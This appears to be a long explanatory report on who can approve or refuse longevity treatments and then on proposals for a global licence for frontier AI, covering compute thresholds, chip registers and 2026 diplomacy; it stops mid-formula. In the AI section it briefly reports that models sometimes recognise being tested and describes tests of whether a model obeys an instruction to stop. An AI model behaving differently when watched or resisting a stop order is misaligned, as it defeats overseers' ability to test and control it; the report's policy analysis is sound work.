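Before giving the drug to people, an American developer must send its results and trial plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to put the trial on hold. An ethics committee must also approve the plan. At Covenant Health, a hospital group in Tennessee, a committee in Knoxville can refuse a trial. Covenant Health's *Statement of Compliance* (2026) explains that the committee follows federal regulations and the international guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards.

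If the trials succeed, the FDA decides whether the company can sell the drug in the United States. The European Commission decides for the European Union, and its approval is the closest thing medicine has to a shared international licence. Insurers then choose whether to pay for the drug, and doctors whether to prescribe it.

| Who refuses | What the refusal stops | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
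| Funder | The research | Another funder, or small donations from the public |
| Ethics committee | The trial as planned | A safer plan |
| National regulator | Trials or sales in that country | Another country, or a drug already on sale for something else |
| Insurer | Payment | Patients who pay for themselves |
| Doctor | The prescription | Another doctor |

Only the regulator's refusal binds a whole country, and it has no force abroad.

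The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot approve or block a treatment at any stage. It publishes a list of essential medicines to help countries decide what to buy, and it checks the quality of some products, such as HIV drugs, for United Nations agencies. It also maintains the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnoses. It planned to include "old age" in the latest edition, but critics feared that doctors would use the label to dismiss older patients' illnesses, so it chose "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" instead. Neither wording would have required a regulator to approve anything. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which did not change the FDA's power over medicines.

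### Approving a drug for ageing

Regulators approve a drug for an indication, meaning a particular condition or purpose. According to Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*, the FDA doesn't recognise ageing as a disease and has never approved a drug for it. This is less of a legal barrier than it sounds, because American law also counts as a drug anything meant to change how the body works, and the FDA has approved contraceptives and a wrinkle treatment.

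It is hard to prove that a drug slows ageing. A trial that followed healthy 50-year-olds until they died would take decades, and regulators don't yet accept a blood test or any other quick measurement as evidence that someone will live longer.

The Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial is an attempt to solve this problem with a cheap diabetes drug. Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024) reports that metformin reduces inflammation and might help protect against heart disease, cancer and cognitive decline. According to the American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial*, researchers at 14 institutions would follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. They would record how long each person went before dying or developing any of several age-related diseases, so they wouldn't have to wait for every participant to die.

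Counting several diseases together makes the trial feasible. Suppose five diseases each strike 1% of untreated participants a year, and the drug cuts each risk by a fifth. Researchers would need about 630 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. In a six-year trial of 3,000 people, only about 160 would develop any given disease, but about 720 would develop at least one of the five.

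The FDA agreed to the idea in 2015. By August 2026 the trial had not begun, and the federation was still looking for "visionary donors". MedPath puts the cost at $45–70 million and says funding has been difficult because metformin is a generic drug. Any manufacturer can sell it, so a company that paid for the trial would share the rewards with competitors that had paid nothing.

There are also scientific reasons to hesitate. Much of the early excitement about metformin came from a study in which diabetics taking it seemed to outlive people without diabetes, but *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* calls that study flawed. Metformin alone did not significantly lengthen the lives of mice in the National Institute on Aging's tests. A disappointing result would still be useful if it established a way to test better drugs.

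### Starting with dogs

Dogs age in many of the same ways as people but die much sooner, so a company can test within a few years whether a drug lengthens their lives. Loyal, a company in San Francisco, is developing three such drugs. In 2023 the FDA accepted that one of them, an injection for large dogs, could reasonably be expected to work. In *FDA Center for Veterinary Medicine agrees Loyal’s data supports reasonable expectation*, Celine Halioua, Loyal's founder and chief executive, writes that the company believes this was the agency's first formal acceptance that a drug could be approved to extend lifespan.

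Loyal is using expanded conditional approval, a route that exists only for animal drugs. The company must provide full evidence of safety and manufacturing quality, but at first it only has to show that the drug can reasonably be expected to work. Halioua explains in *What is FDA conditional approval?* that the company can then sell the drug for up to five years while it finishes the studies needed for full approval.

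Loyal's daily pill for older dogs, LOY-002, is furthest along. The FDA accepted the evidence on its effectiveness in February 2025 and the evidence on its safety in January 2026 (Loyal, 2026). Sidewalk Dog reports that the company tested the drug in more than 400 dogs, at up to five times the intended dose, and found no significant harm. In June 2026 the company was still working on the manufacturing requirements. Its main study of the pill has enrolled 1,300 dogs at 70 veterinary clinics. The company expects conditional approval of its two drugs for large dogs in 2027.

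If the FDA approves LOY-002, it will be the first drug the agency has approved for extending lifespan in any species (dvm360, 2026). Approval would show that regulators can judge a claim about lifespan, but it would not let doctors give the drug to people. A human trial would take much longer, and the agency's faster routes for human medicines are mainly for serious diseases.

### Using a drug approved for something else

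Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, an American doctor can usually prescribe it for another, which is called off-label use. Rapamycin has been sold since 1999 to stop the body rejecting transplanted kidneys. Live in the Future reports that it also raises the median lifespan of mice by 14–26%, and that longevity clinics now prescribe it for $30 to $80 a month. So whether a healthy 60-year-old can take rapamycin against ageing is mostly up to that person and a willing doctor.

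They have little evidence to go on. The longest trial in healthy people so far, PEARL, ran for 48 weeks. Moel et al. (2025) gave participants a placebo or a weekly dose of 5 or 10 milligrams of rapamycin. The charity Lifespan.io raised much of the money from the public in 2021 (Fight Aging!, *First Results from the PEARL Trial of Rapamycin*, 2024). The trial's public record lists the condition as "Aging" (*Participatory Evaluation (of) Aging (With) Rapamycin (for) Longevity Study (PEARL)*, 2020), so the lack of an approved indication did not prevent the research.

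Of the 129 people who enrolled in the rapamycin trial, 114 finished. The drug did not reduce fat around the internal organs, which was the trial's main measure. The journal's summary (Aging, 2025) describes the treatment as "relatively safe" and reports that women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and had less pain.

That is a weak reason to take the drug. The researchers looked at many outcomes, separately for men and women and at two doses. With the usual 5% limit for false positives, twenty independent comparisons of a useless drug with a placebo have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent effect. The company behind the study, AgelessRx, also sells rapamycin. But the participants took a specially prepared version that the body absorbs only about a third as well as the standard tablets, so the trial may have understated both the benefits and the harms. A year is too short to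 show whether the drug extends life.

### Montana opens a separate route

Off-label prescribing works only for drugs already on the market, but Montana has created a way to sell newer ones. Its first "right to try" law, in 2015, let terminally ill patients take some unapproved drugs. *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* explains that the state dropped the terminal-illness requirement in 2023, then narrowly passed a second law in 2025 to license clinics. White (2025), in *Morals in medicine*, found sceptics in both parties, but also interest from venture capitalists and biotechnology companies around the country.

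The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025) requires a drug to have completed phase 1, the first stage of human testing, which mainly checks safety and dosage. The drug must also remain in an FDA-approved trial or have a documented safety record. The patient has to consider the approved treatments, get a health care provider's recommendation and give informed consent. Insurers don't have to cover the treatment. A clinic pays $10,000 to apply for a licence and must spend 2% of its net profits on access to care for Montana residents.

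The detailed rules took effect on 25 July 2026. According to the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), each clinic needs a review board of at least five people, including a doctor licensed in Montana, a researcher and an ethicist. The board approves treatments and publishes a yearly summary of their results and serious harms. Clinics must report serious harms to the state within five days.

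A private company runs the only board so far. MIT Technology Review's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* reports that the company belongs to the Infinita group, founded by Niklas Anzinger, a longevity investor who helped draft the 2025 law. Drug companies pay $12,500 for a review. The first two applications were for nerve damage and hearing loss, not ageing. In July the organisers expected the first clinic to open around the end of 2026. By early September the state had its first approved drug, and Anzinger expected at least ten applications over the next year.

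Federal law could still stop this. It generally forbids companies to ship unapproved drugs across state lines except for trials, and the federal right-to-try law of 2018 makes an exception only for people with life-threatening conditions. A healthy person buying a longevity drug in Montana does not qualify. Goodwin's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (2026) lists as unsettled whether the FDA might enforce federal law against treatments Montana allows, and how far federal law overrides the state's. American states have allowed cannabis sales for years under a similar conflict because federal officials mostly left them alone, but that tolerance depends on the administration in power.

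The FDA told MIT Technology Review that it doesn't comment on state legislation, but it still has informal power over any company that hopes to sell its drug in the other forty-nine states. The head of Ceres Brain Therapeutics, a French company, likes Montana's system but won't apply for now, because an accident there might damage the company's chances of national approval.

### Is the evidence good enough to sell?

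A phase 1 trial may involve as few as ten healthy people. If a drug seriously harms one user in a hundred, there is a 90% chance that it will harm none of them. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually fail, according to Gizmodo's report on ethicists' objections to the law. The law firm Duane Morris expects failures in Montana and warns clinics and manufacturers to prepare for accusations of fraud and deceptive marketing. Montana does have reviews and compulsory reports, so the firm goes a little too far in saying that there is no regulator like the FDA to catch a harmful treatment. But nobody has to show in a controlled trial that the treatment works.

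The state health department also declined to require review by an ordinary research ethics committee, on the grounds that the clinics don't run clinical trials. The lack of trials worries people who want better evidence. A patient with nerve pain can at least notice whether it gets better, but without a comparison group neither the clinic nor a healthy 70-year-old can tell whether a longevity drug helped.

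The board is funded by fees from the companies it reviews, although its members can't have a financial interest in the clinics they serve, and three of the first five are respected figures in ageing research. The FDA charges companies fees too, but a company that dislikes its decision can't go to a competing agency. In Montana anyone may set up a competing board, and a clinic can choose which one to hire. If boards start competing for business, the most lenient could attract the most applicants, much as the most eager actor decides for everyone in the unilateralist's curse.

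Supporters reply that people already go abroad for these treatments or buy them from unregulated clinics at home. Matt Kaeberlein, a scientist on the board, calls Montana's system a "middle ground". This is a fair argument for healthy people who would otherwise travel, but a weaker one for the seriously ill, because the FDA already has a programme for giving them unapproved drugs and grants more than 99% of requests. However, companies can only recover their costs under that programme, while in Montana they can charge what they like, so some may offer drugs there that they would otherwise have withheld.

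### Próspera

People who travel often go to Próspera, a privately run city on the Honduran island of Roatán. A 2013 law allowed special zones to write many of their own rules. Businesses in Próspera's regulated industries can adopt the rules of an approved foreign country or propose their own, and they need insurance against claims. This is about the closest medicine has come to replacing prior approval with liability.

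One company, Minicircle, sold a muscle-building gene therapy there for about $25,000. Its evidence came from a small study without a placebo group. Insurance, like liability, usually works poorly for slow harms, such as a cancer that appears fifteen years later, and it does little for a customer whose treatment had no effect.

Próspera's legal position is uncertain. The Honduran congress repealed the law behind the zones in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional in 2024. The developers argue that investment treaties protect them and have brought an international claim against Honduras for almost $11 billion. The city has continued to operate, and in July 2026 MIT Technology Review described a clinic there that sells experimental stem-cell and gene therapies. But Anzinger, who built a community in Próspera, now thinks Montana is the better model because it builds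 on existing regulation.

### Would longer lives harm other people?

None of these authorities considers whether it would be good for society if people lived to 120, and none has the job of refusing a treatment on the grounds that longer lives would harm everyone else. An ethics committee protects the volunteers, and a drug regulator compares the benefits and risks for patients.

The physician and philosopher Leon Kass argues in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001) that knowing we will die makes us take life seriously, and that people with many more years might do less with them. Kass chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, whose report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) adds that people might postpone commitments and have fewer children, and that older people might keep the best jobs while younger ones waited. The council did not recommend a ban.

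Under Mill's harm principle, people who agree with Kass may refuse the drug for themselves but not for other people. The objection from Kass's council that the old would keep the best jobs is different, because this would harm the young without their consent.

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who served on the same council, makes this his central argument. He has called life extension a negative externality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that societies adapt partly because one generation replaces another, and he wants national regulators, and eventually international ones, to control biotechnology.

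Some evidence supports the general idea. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Afterwards, researchers who had not worked with them published about 8% more papers in the dead scientists' fields. But 8% is a modest gain, and the scientists' own collaborators published much less. Universities could also make room for newcomers by limiting how long anyone controls a department or a grant committee, which seems better than relying on deaths to open those positions.

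Others worry that only the rich will get the treatment. The philosopher John K. Davis acknowledges in *New Methuselahs* (2018) that dying at 80 may be harder to bear when richer people are living to 150, but he still defends developing life extension. He argues that the extra years gained by those who get it outweigh the added distress of those who don't, and that governments should subsidise access instead of stopping the research. John Harris, a British bioethicist, similarly argues in *Intimations of Immortality* (2000) that hospitals give kidney transplants to some patients even though they can't provide them for all.

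These replies are convincing as arguments against a ban, which would deprive some people of years of life without giving any to others, but they are weaker as a defense of the inequality. Life expectancy is already about 85 in Japan and 55 in Chad, and an expensive gene therapy would widen that gap. A generic pill might not, because rapamycin and metformin are cheap enough for many governments to provide if they turn out to work.

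Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) argues against accepting death from old age. In the story, a dragon demands ten thousand people a day, and later a hundred thousand. The kingdom becomes efficient at delivering them by train, and wise men say that the dragon gives life meaning. When engineers finally kill it with a missile, the king realises how many people he could have saved by starting sooner. The fable is a good reply to Kass, since almost nobody would invent the dragon if it didn't exist. But it doesn't answer Fukuyama, because it ends just as the kingdom has to reorganise itself around people who no longer die.

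### How many more people would there be?

Davis regards overpopulation as the most serious objection. In the worst case, if nobody died of anything and births stayed at about 130 million a year, the world's population would rise from 8.3 billion now to nearly 15 billion in fifty years. The United Nations expects about 10.2 billion by then, with a peak of around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

A real drug would do much less. In the long run, a stable population equals annual births multiplied by life expectancy, so adding ten years to the present average of about 73 would make it 14% larger. In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova modelled a far more radical change, in which people in Sweden stopped ageing at 60. In their projection, the country's population grew by 22% over a century, from 9.1 million to 11 million.

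The increase is so small because Swedes have few children. Suppose people never died, and each couple had *c* children. Each generation would be *c*/2 times the size of the one before. If *c* is less than 2, the total number of people approaches a limit of

1/(1 − *c*/2)

times the first generation.

| Children per couple | Eventual population, compared with the first generation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
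| 1.5 | 4 times |
| 1.8 | 10 times |
| 2 or more | No limit |

Even immortality need not make the population grow forever, but if couples have more than two surviving children, it grows exponentially even when everyone dies at 80. Most people now live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to replace the parents. The danger is that longer lives would raise that number, for example if doctors also learned to delay menopause and people raised a second family at 70.

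Davis's solution is to require anyone who takes the treatment to accept a limit on how many children they have. This would work in theory, but a government would have to police births among people taking an ordinary medicine, and China's one-child policy led to forced abortions and sterilisations. The rule would also be unnecessary in countries where the population is about to shrink. It would be more reasonable to keep the idea for a country where births stayed high after most people had begun to live much longer.

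### Do people want it?

In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 2,012 American adults, 56% said they would not want treatments that let the average person live to at least 120, and 38% said they would. But 68% thought most other people would want the treatments, and 79% agreed that everyone who wanted them should be able to get them. Many still had doubts about the effects. The treatments would be bad for society according to 51%, while 41% expected them to be good. Roughly two-thirds thought that only the wealthy would have access and that longer lives would strain natural resources.

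Answers depend heavily on the kind of old age people imagine. When Donner and colleagues told about 1,000 people to assume that they would stay mentally and physically young, a large majority wanted to live to 120 or beyond (*Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, 2016). Pew's respondents may have been picturing forty more years of frailty, which is not what researchers hope to offer.

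These are old surveys of one country about treatments that don't exist, so they can't predict a world vote. But Pew's results show that someone can think a technology will be bad for society and still oppose keeping it from people who want it, so a campaign for a worldwide ban could not simply count the 51% as supporters.

### Which effects would need a common decision

The effects on pensions are large, but a country can handle them alone. Suppose people work from 20 to 65 and die at 85. They work 2.25 years for each year of retirement. If they live to 105 and still stop at 65, that ratio falls to about 1.1. Raising the retirement age to 79 would restore it, and should be bearable if the extra years are healthy. If the drug kept people alive but not fit to work, governments would need higher taxes or smaller pensions instead.

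Tax systems would need other changes, because a child whose parents died at 120 might inherit at 90, and a treasury that taxes estates would wait decades longer for its money. Taxing wealth while its owners are alive would bring in revenue sooner and stop fortunes from building up untaxed. Countries with low birth rates could make it easier to raise children, and those with high birth rates could expand access to contraception. If a larger population burned more fuel, a treaty on emissions would address the damage directly, whoever caused it.

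Entrenched rulers are a harder case because a dictator's wars also harm foreigners. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. But a worldwide ban on longevity drugs would be least effective against such rulers, who could have the drugs made in secret while their citizens went without. Term limits are the obvious remedy in countries that can enforce them, but other countries may have no remedy.

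States would have decades to adjust to these effects, so none of them justifies making patients wait for global approval. The exception is a treatment designed to spread from person to person. Around 2000, Spanish scientists tested a vaccine that spread by itself between rabbits on a small island. An anti-ageing therapy that spread between people in the same way would reach those who had refused it and countries whose regulators had never reviewed it, and nobody could recall it. Developers should need international approval before releasing any treatment that spreads this way, whether or not it extends life.

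## Could frontier AI be put under a global licence?

A country that banned a dangerous AI model at home could still be harmed by it, just as it could by a therapy that spread by itself. This is why some people want a global licence for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No such licence exists, but researchers and campaigners have described in some detail how one might work. In several of their designs, the international body would check that each country's own regulator was ruling on particular models, rather than judging models itself.

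### The main designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists eight tasks that international bodies could take on for AI, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips. It groups them into four possible institutions: a scientific commission, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that spreads access to AI, and a joint safety laboratory. The standards organisation would handle licences, but the paper leaves open how much power it should have.

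*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its own regulator enforced agreed minimum standards on AI developers. Certified countries would then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips.

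Haydn Belfield, who studies AI policy, based a 2025 proposal on nuclear non-proliferation. An international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. National regulators would license large training runs, large data centres and new uses of powerful models, within limits set by a treaty, and a joint international laboratory would do the most advanced research.

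The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025 that proposes a ban instead of a licence. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid large training runs and research that brings superintelligence closer. In Bostrom's open global investment model, also from 2025, companies would by contrast build advanced AI under their own government's rules, and people anywhere in the world could buy shares in them.

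| Design | What triggers control | Who can refuse | A country that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Ability to endanger public safety | National regulator | Loses export markets, perhaps chips |
| Belfield | Computing used in training | National regulator | Cannot import advanced chips |
| ControlAI | Computing used, and some dangerous abilities | National regulator, within treaty limits | Has no part in the joint laboratory |
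| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10²⁴ operations in training | Nobody may approve a larger run | Loses chips and faces sanctions, or force as a last resort |
| Bostrom | No international trigger | Home government or company board | Its citizens can still buy shares |

### From application to release

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 15 trillion tokens of text, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The run will therefore need about

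6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The company can calculate this before it rents any chips, so a law can require it to apply for a licence in advance.

But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to a model's danger. It would be better to test whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or do an AI researcher's job, but nobody can do that until at least part of the model exists. A workable licence would probably require developers to apply if they used more than a set amount of computing, then allow them to continue or not depending on the test results.

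The company would apply to its own national regulator. Belfield suggests the regulator could assess the risks and approve the training run before it starts, receive reports from data centres on how customers use them, and decide again before the model is released. ControlAI would require the data centre's operator to get a licence too, which would give officials a second party to question if the developer says nothing.

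Examiners could test the model at agreed points during training. They would look for dangerous skills in biology and computer hacking, and check whether the model obeys an instruction to stop and how well the company protects it from theft. These tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test is less reassuring.

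The standard of proof may matter more than any of these steps, because two countries could follow identical procedures and still have opposite policies if their standards differed. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the Statement on Superintelligence. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he asks every country to make AI companies "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe", both before development and before release. Nobody knows how to guarantee this for a very capable model, so a regulator that took the demand literally would refuse every application, while one that asked only for evidence of reasonable care might refuse hardly any.

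The national regulator can stop a company from starting or make it stop. But if the regulator approves a company, the international body in Trager and colleagues' design can't overrule that approval. The body can only judge that the country's regulation is too weak and withdraw its certificate. So this isn't global authorisation in the strict sense, and the International Seabed Authority has more direct power over a mining company than this body would have over an AI developer.

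Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits its member states, but it doesn't ground planes. Trager and colleagues explain that the American aviation authority can ban a country's airlines from the United States if the country doesn't meet the standards, and that China accepts foreign pilots' licences only from countries whose requirements meet the standards. The United States and China, the two main rivals in AI, have therefore accepted such a system for aircraft.

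National regulators are the weak point, because they may want their own countries' companies to win. If each regulator decides alone, the most permissive one sets the level of risk for everybody, as in the unilateralist's curse. Certifying regulators is supposed to prevent this by examining results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, assesses countries on eleven outcomes and publishes lists of those with weak controls. AI regulators would be harder to assess by results, because a country could take large risks for years without a disaster.

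Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, no official could approve a training run above 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would not depend on a regulator's judgement. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be allowed under monitoring, and people could keep using existing models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit.

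### Checking chips and data centres

Verification, or checking that a party is keeping to an agreement, gets harder as the limit gets lower. The table is based on a developer that runs Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, at 40% of their top speed and wants to finish in 100 days. Newer chips are several times faster.

| Operations in training | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
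| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

An agreement that covers only the largest training runs could be checked at a few dozen sites. A site that draws 400 megawatts uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see it under construction. An agreement with a low limit would require accounting for nearly every advanced chip, because a site with 290 chips can fit inside an ordinary building.

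Inspectors would start by counting chips, much as they do with uranium. Manufacturers would give each chip an identity number and report who bought it, owners would report any move, and inspectors would compare the records with what they found on site. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring such a register. The draft treaty would require owners to declare any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. On the table's assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the treaty's ceiling.

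Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether the results match the snapshots. No international agreement has used such a system yet.

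Several checks together might be reliable enough, though no single one would be. Besides chip records and inspections, governments could use intelligence agencies and protect employees who report violations. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a large secret project, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would detect it. That chance would be lower if the methods tended to fail in the same cases.

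Inspection is also risky because inspectors could take home what they learn about how a model works. Trager and colleagues would leave company visits mostly to national regulators, which protects secrets but requires other countries to trust those regulators. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that automated monitoring, perhaps done by AI, could examine large training runs without exposing what is in them. Both sides would have to trust the monitoring system for this to work.

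The certification design deliberately leaves a larger gap by covering only civilian AI. It excludes systems that a state builds under its own authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect progress on regulating military AI to be slow, and hope that civilian rules will be a testing ground. But a dangerous model is just as dangerous when an army owns it, and a government that found civilian rules inconvenient would have a reason to move the work into military programmes. Belfield's chip agreement and the draft treaty cover more, but are harder to agree on.

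### What happens to a country that stays out

A licence that binds only its supporters would leave the most reckless developer free. The usual proposal is to use trade restrictions to get countries to join. If the largest markets refused products that depended on uncertified AI, a country with an AI industry would lose customers by staying out. Trager and colleagues would go further and withdraw certification from any country that didn't enforce these import bans itself. Each country's law would then require enforcement, so countries would have to cooperate to avoid punishing an offender, rather than to punish one as they normally do.

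There is some evidence that such pressure works. Far more countries follow the money-laundering standards than belong to the task force that writes them, because being on its blacklist makes banking difficult. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, in which treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because governments sign trade agreements to do what they already want, so the result might not apply to safety rules.

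The pressure also works best on countries that need the others more than the others need them. The United States can bar a small country's airlines with little harm to itself. But American companies make the leading AI models, and Europe would hurt its own businesses by refusing them. Withholding chips has the same limitation, because the United States and a few allies supply the chips and the machines for making them. A trade-based licence is therefore plausible if the United States leads it, but much less so if it stays out.

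China is a different case because the United States already limits its access to advanced chips as a rival, not because its regulation is poor. Belfield's bargain would attract China only if Washington were willing to sell it better chips in return for inspections, but Washington is tightening the limits. In mid-November it placed new restrictions on chips for China, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to develop its own. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, the offer of chips will lose most of its value.

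Besides using trade, the draft treaty would let its members respond to a dangerous project anywhere with sanctions, chip seizures and ultimately force, even against a country that never signed. This is consistent with the institute's belief that one violation could kill everyone. But under this provision, a mistaken report could start a war. The threat would also be least credible against nuclear powers, which include several of the countries most able to build advanced AI.

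### What governments agreed in 2026

The only formal result between the two leading countries, China and the United States, is an agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They reached it during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House gave matching accounts, although *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes a Chinese analyst who thought that working groups and crisis channels could make relations more stable.

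The channel is a weak form of notification. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that the two countries would share testing methods and be able to alert each other directly. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

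It is not clear that the dialogue met in November as planned. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, but a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Bessent said after the leaders' meeting that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human taking part. This extends a promise that President Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise concerns how armies use AI and doesn't limit how powerful a model anyone may build.

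These steps are small, but small steps have sometimes come before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But the Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened both governments, and they had been negotiating about tests for five years.

### What leaders only urged

A larger group of governments has asked for more. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed a statement on 21 September that Finland and Norway had organised. They came from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Commission. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks members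 of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories have not agreed to create this institution, and as they describe it, it could call a meeting but not refuse a licence. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign. Still, the signatories call for verification and thresholds, two of the main parts of a licensing system, which is more than most governments had publicly supported before.

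Two days later the heads of three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. AsiaOne's *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". At the General Assembly the day before, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

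China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming a clique and forcing others to take sides, though he didn't reject cooperation. He wanted every country to be free to choose its own technology and promoted open-source models, which anyone can download. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the designs above. A certification scheme that began among American allies would closely resemble the clique he described, and no regulator can withdraw a model that people have already copied.

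In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither man has offered to let foreign inspectors into his country's data centres. Such an offer would be much better evidence of their intentions than general statements about safety.

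Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

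Independent checks would be useful, but none of the four aims gives anyone the power to refuse a training run. The G20 cannot enforce its agreements, and it normally works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the support of both. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, also lists pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

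The United Nations now has an independent scientific panel on AI that resembles the commission, one of the four institutions proposed in 2023. According to Aguirre, the panel warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling". It can inform governments but has no authority over developers.

### Limits that wear out

Any fixed limit on computing becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer who stayed just under a limit of 10²⁵ operations could build a model in 2030 that would take 10²⁷ operations to train today.

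Regulators could lower the limit to keep up. After four years it would be 10²³, and they would have to monitor sites with about 29 chips instead of 2,900. The checks would reach further into ordinary business and university research each year. Large computers would also be cheaper, so more people would own them.

The alternative is to slow the research itself, which the draft treaty does by prohibiting work that makes training much more efficient or undermines verification. This deals with the cause, but governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue, and much of this research has peaceful uses. That is a far more serious restriction than licensing a few very large projects. A licence is therefore most practical as a way to gain several years, and its supporters need to know what they would do with that time.

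### Trust between rivals

Suppose that a country would gain *G* from a secret project that nobody discovered, and lose *L* if others caught it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

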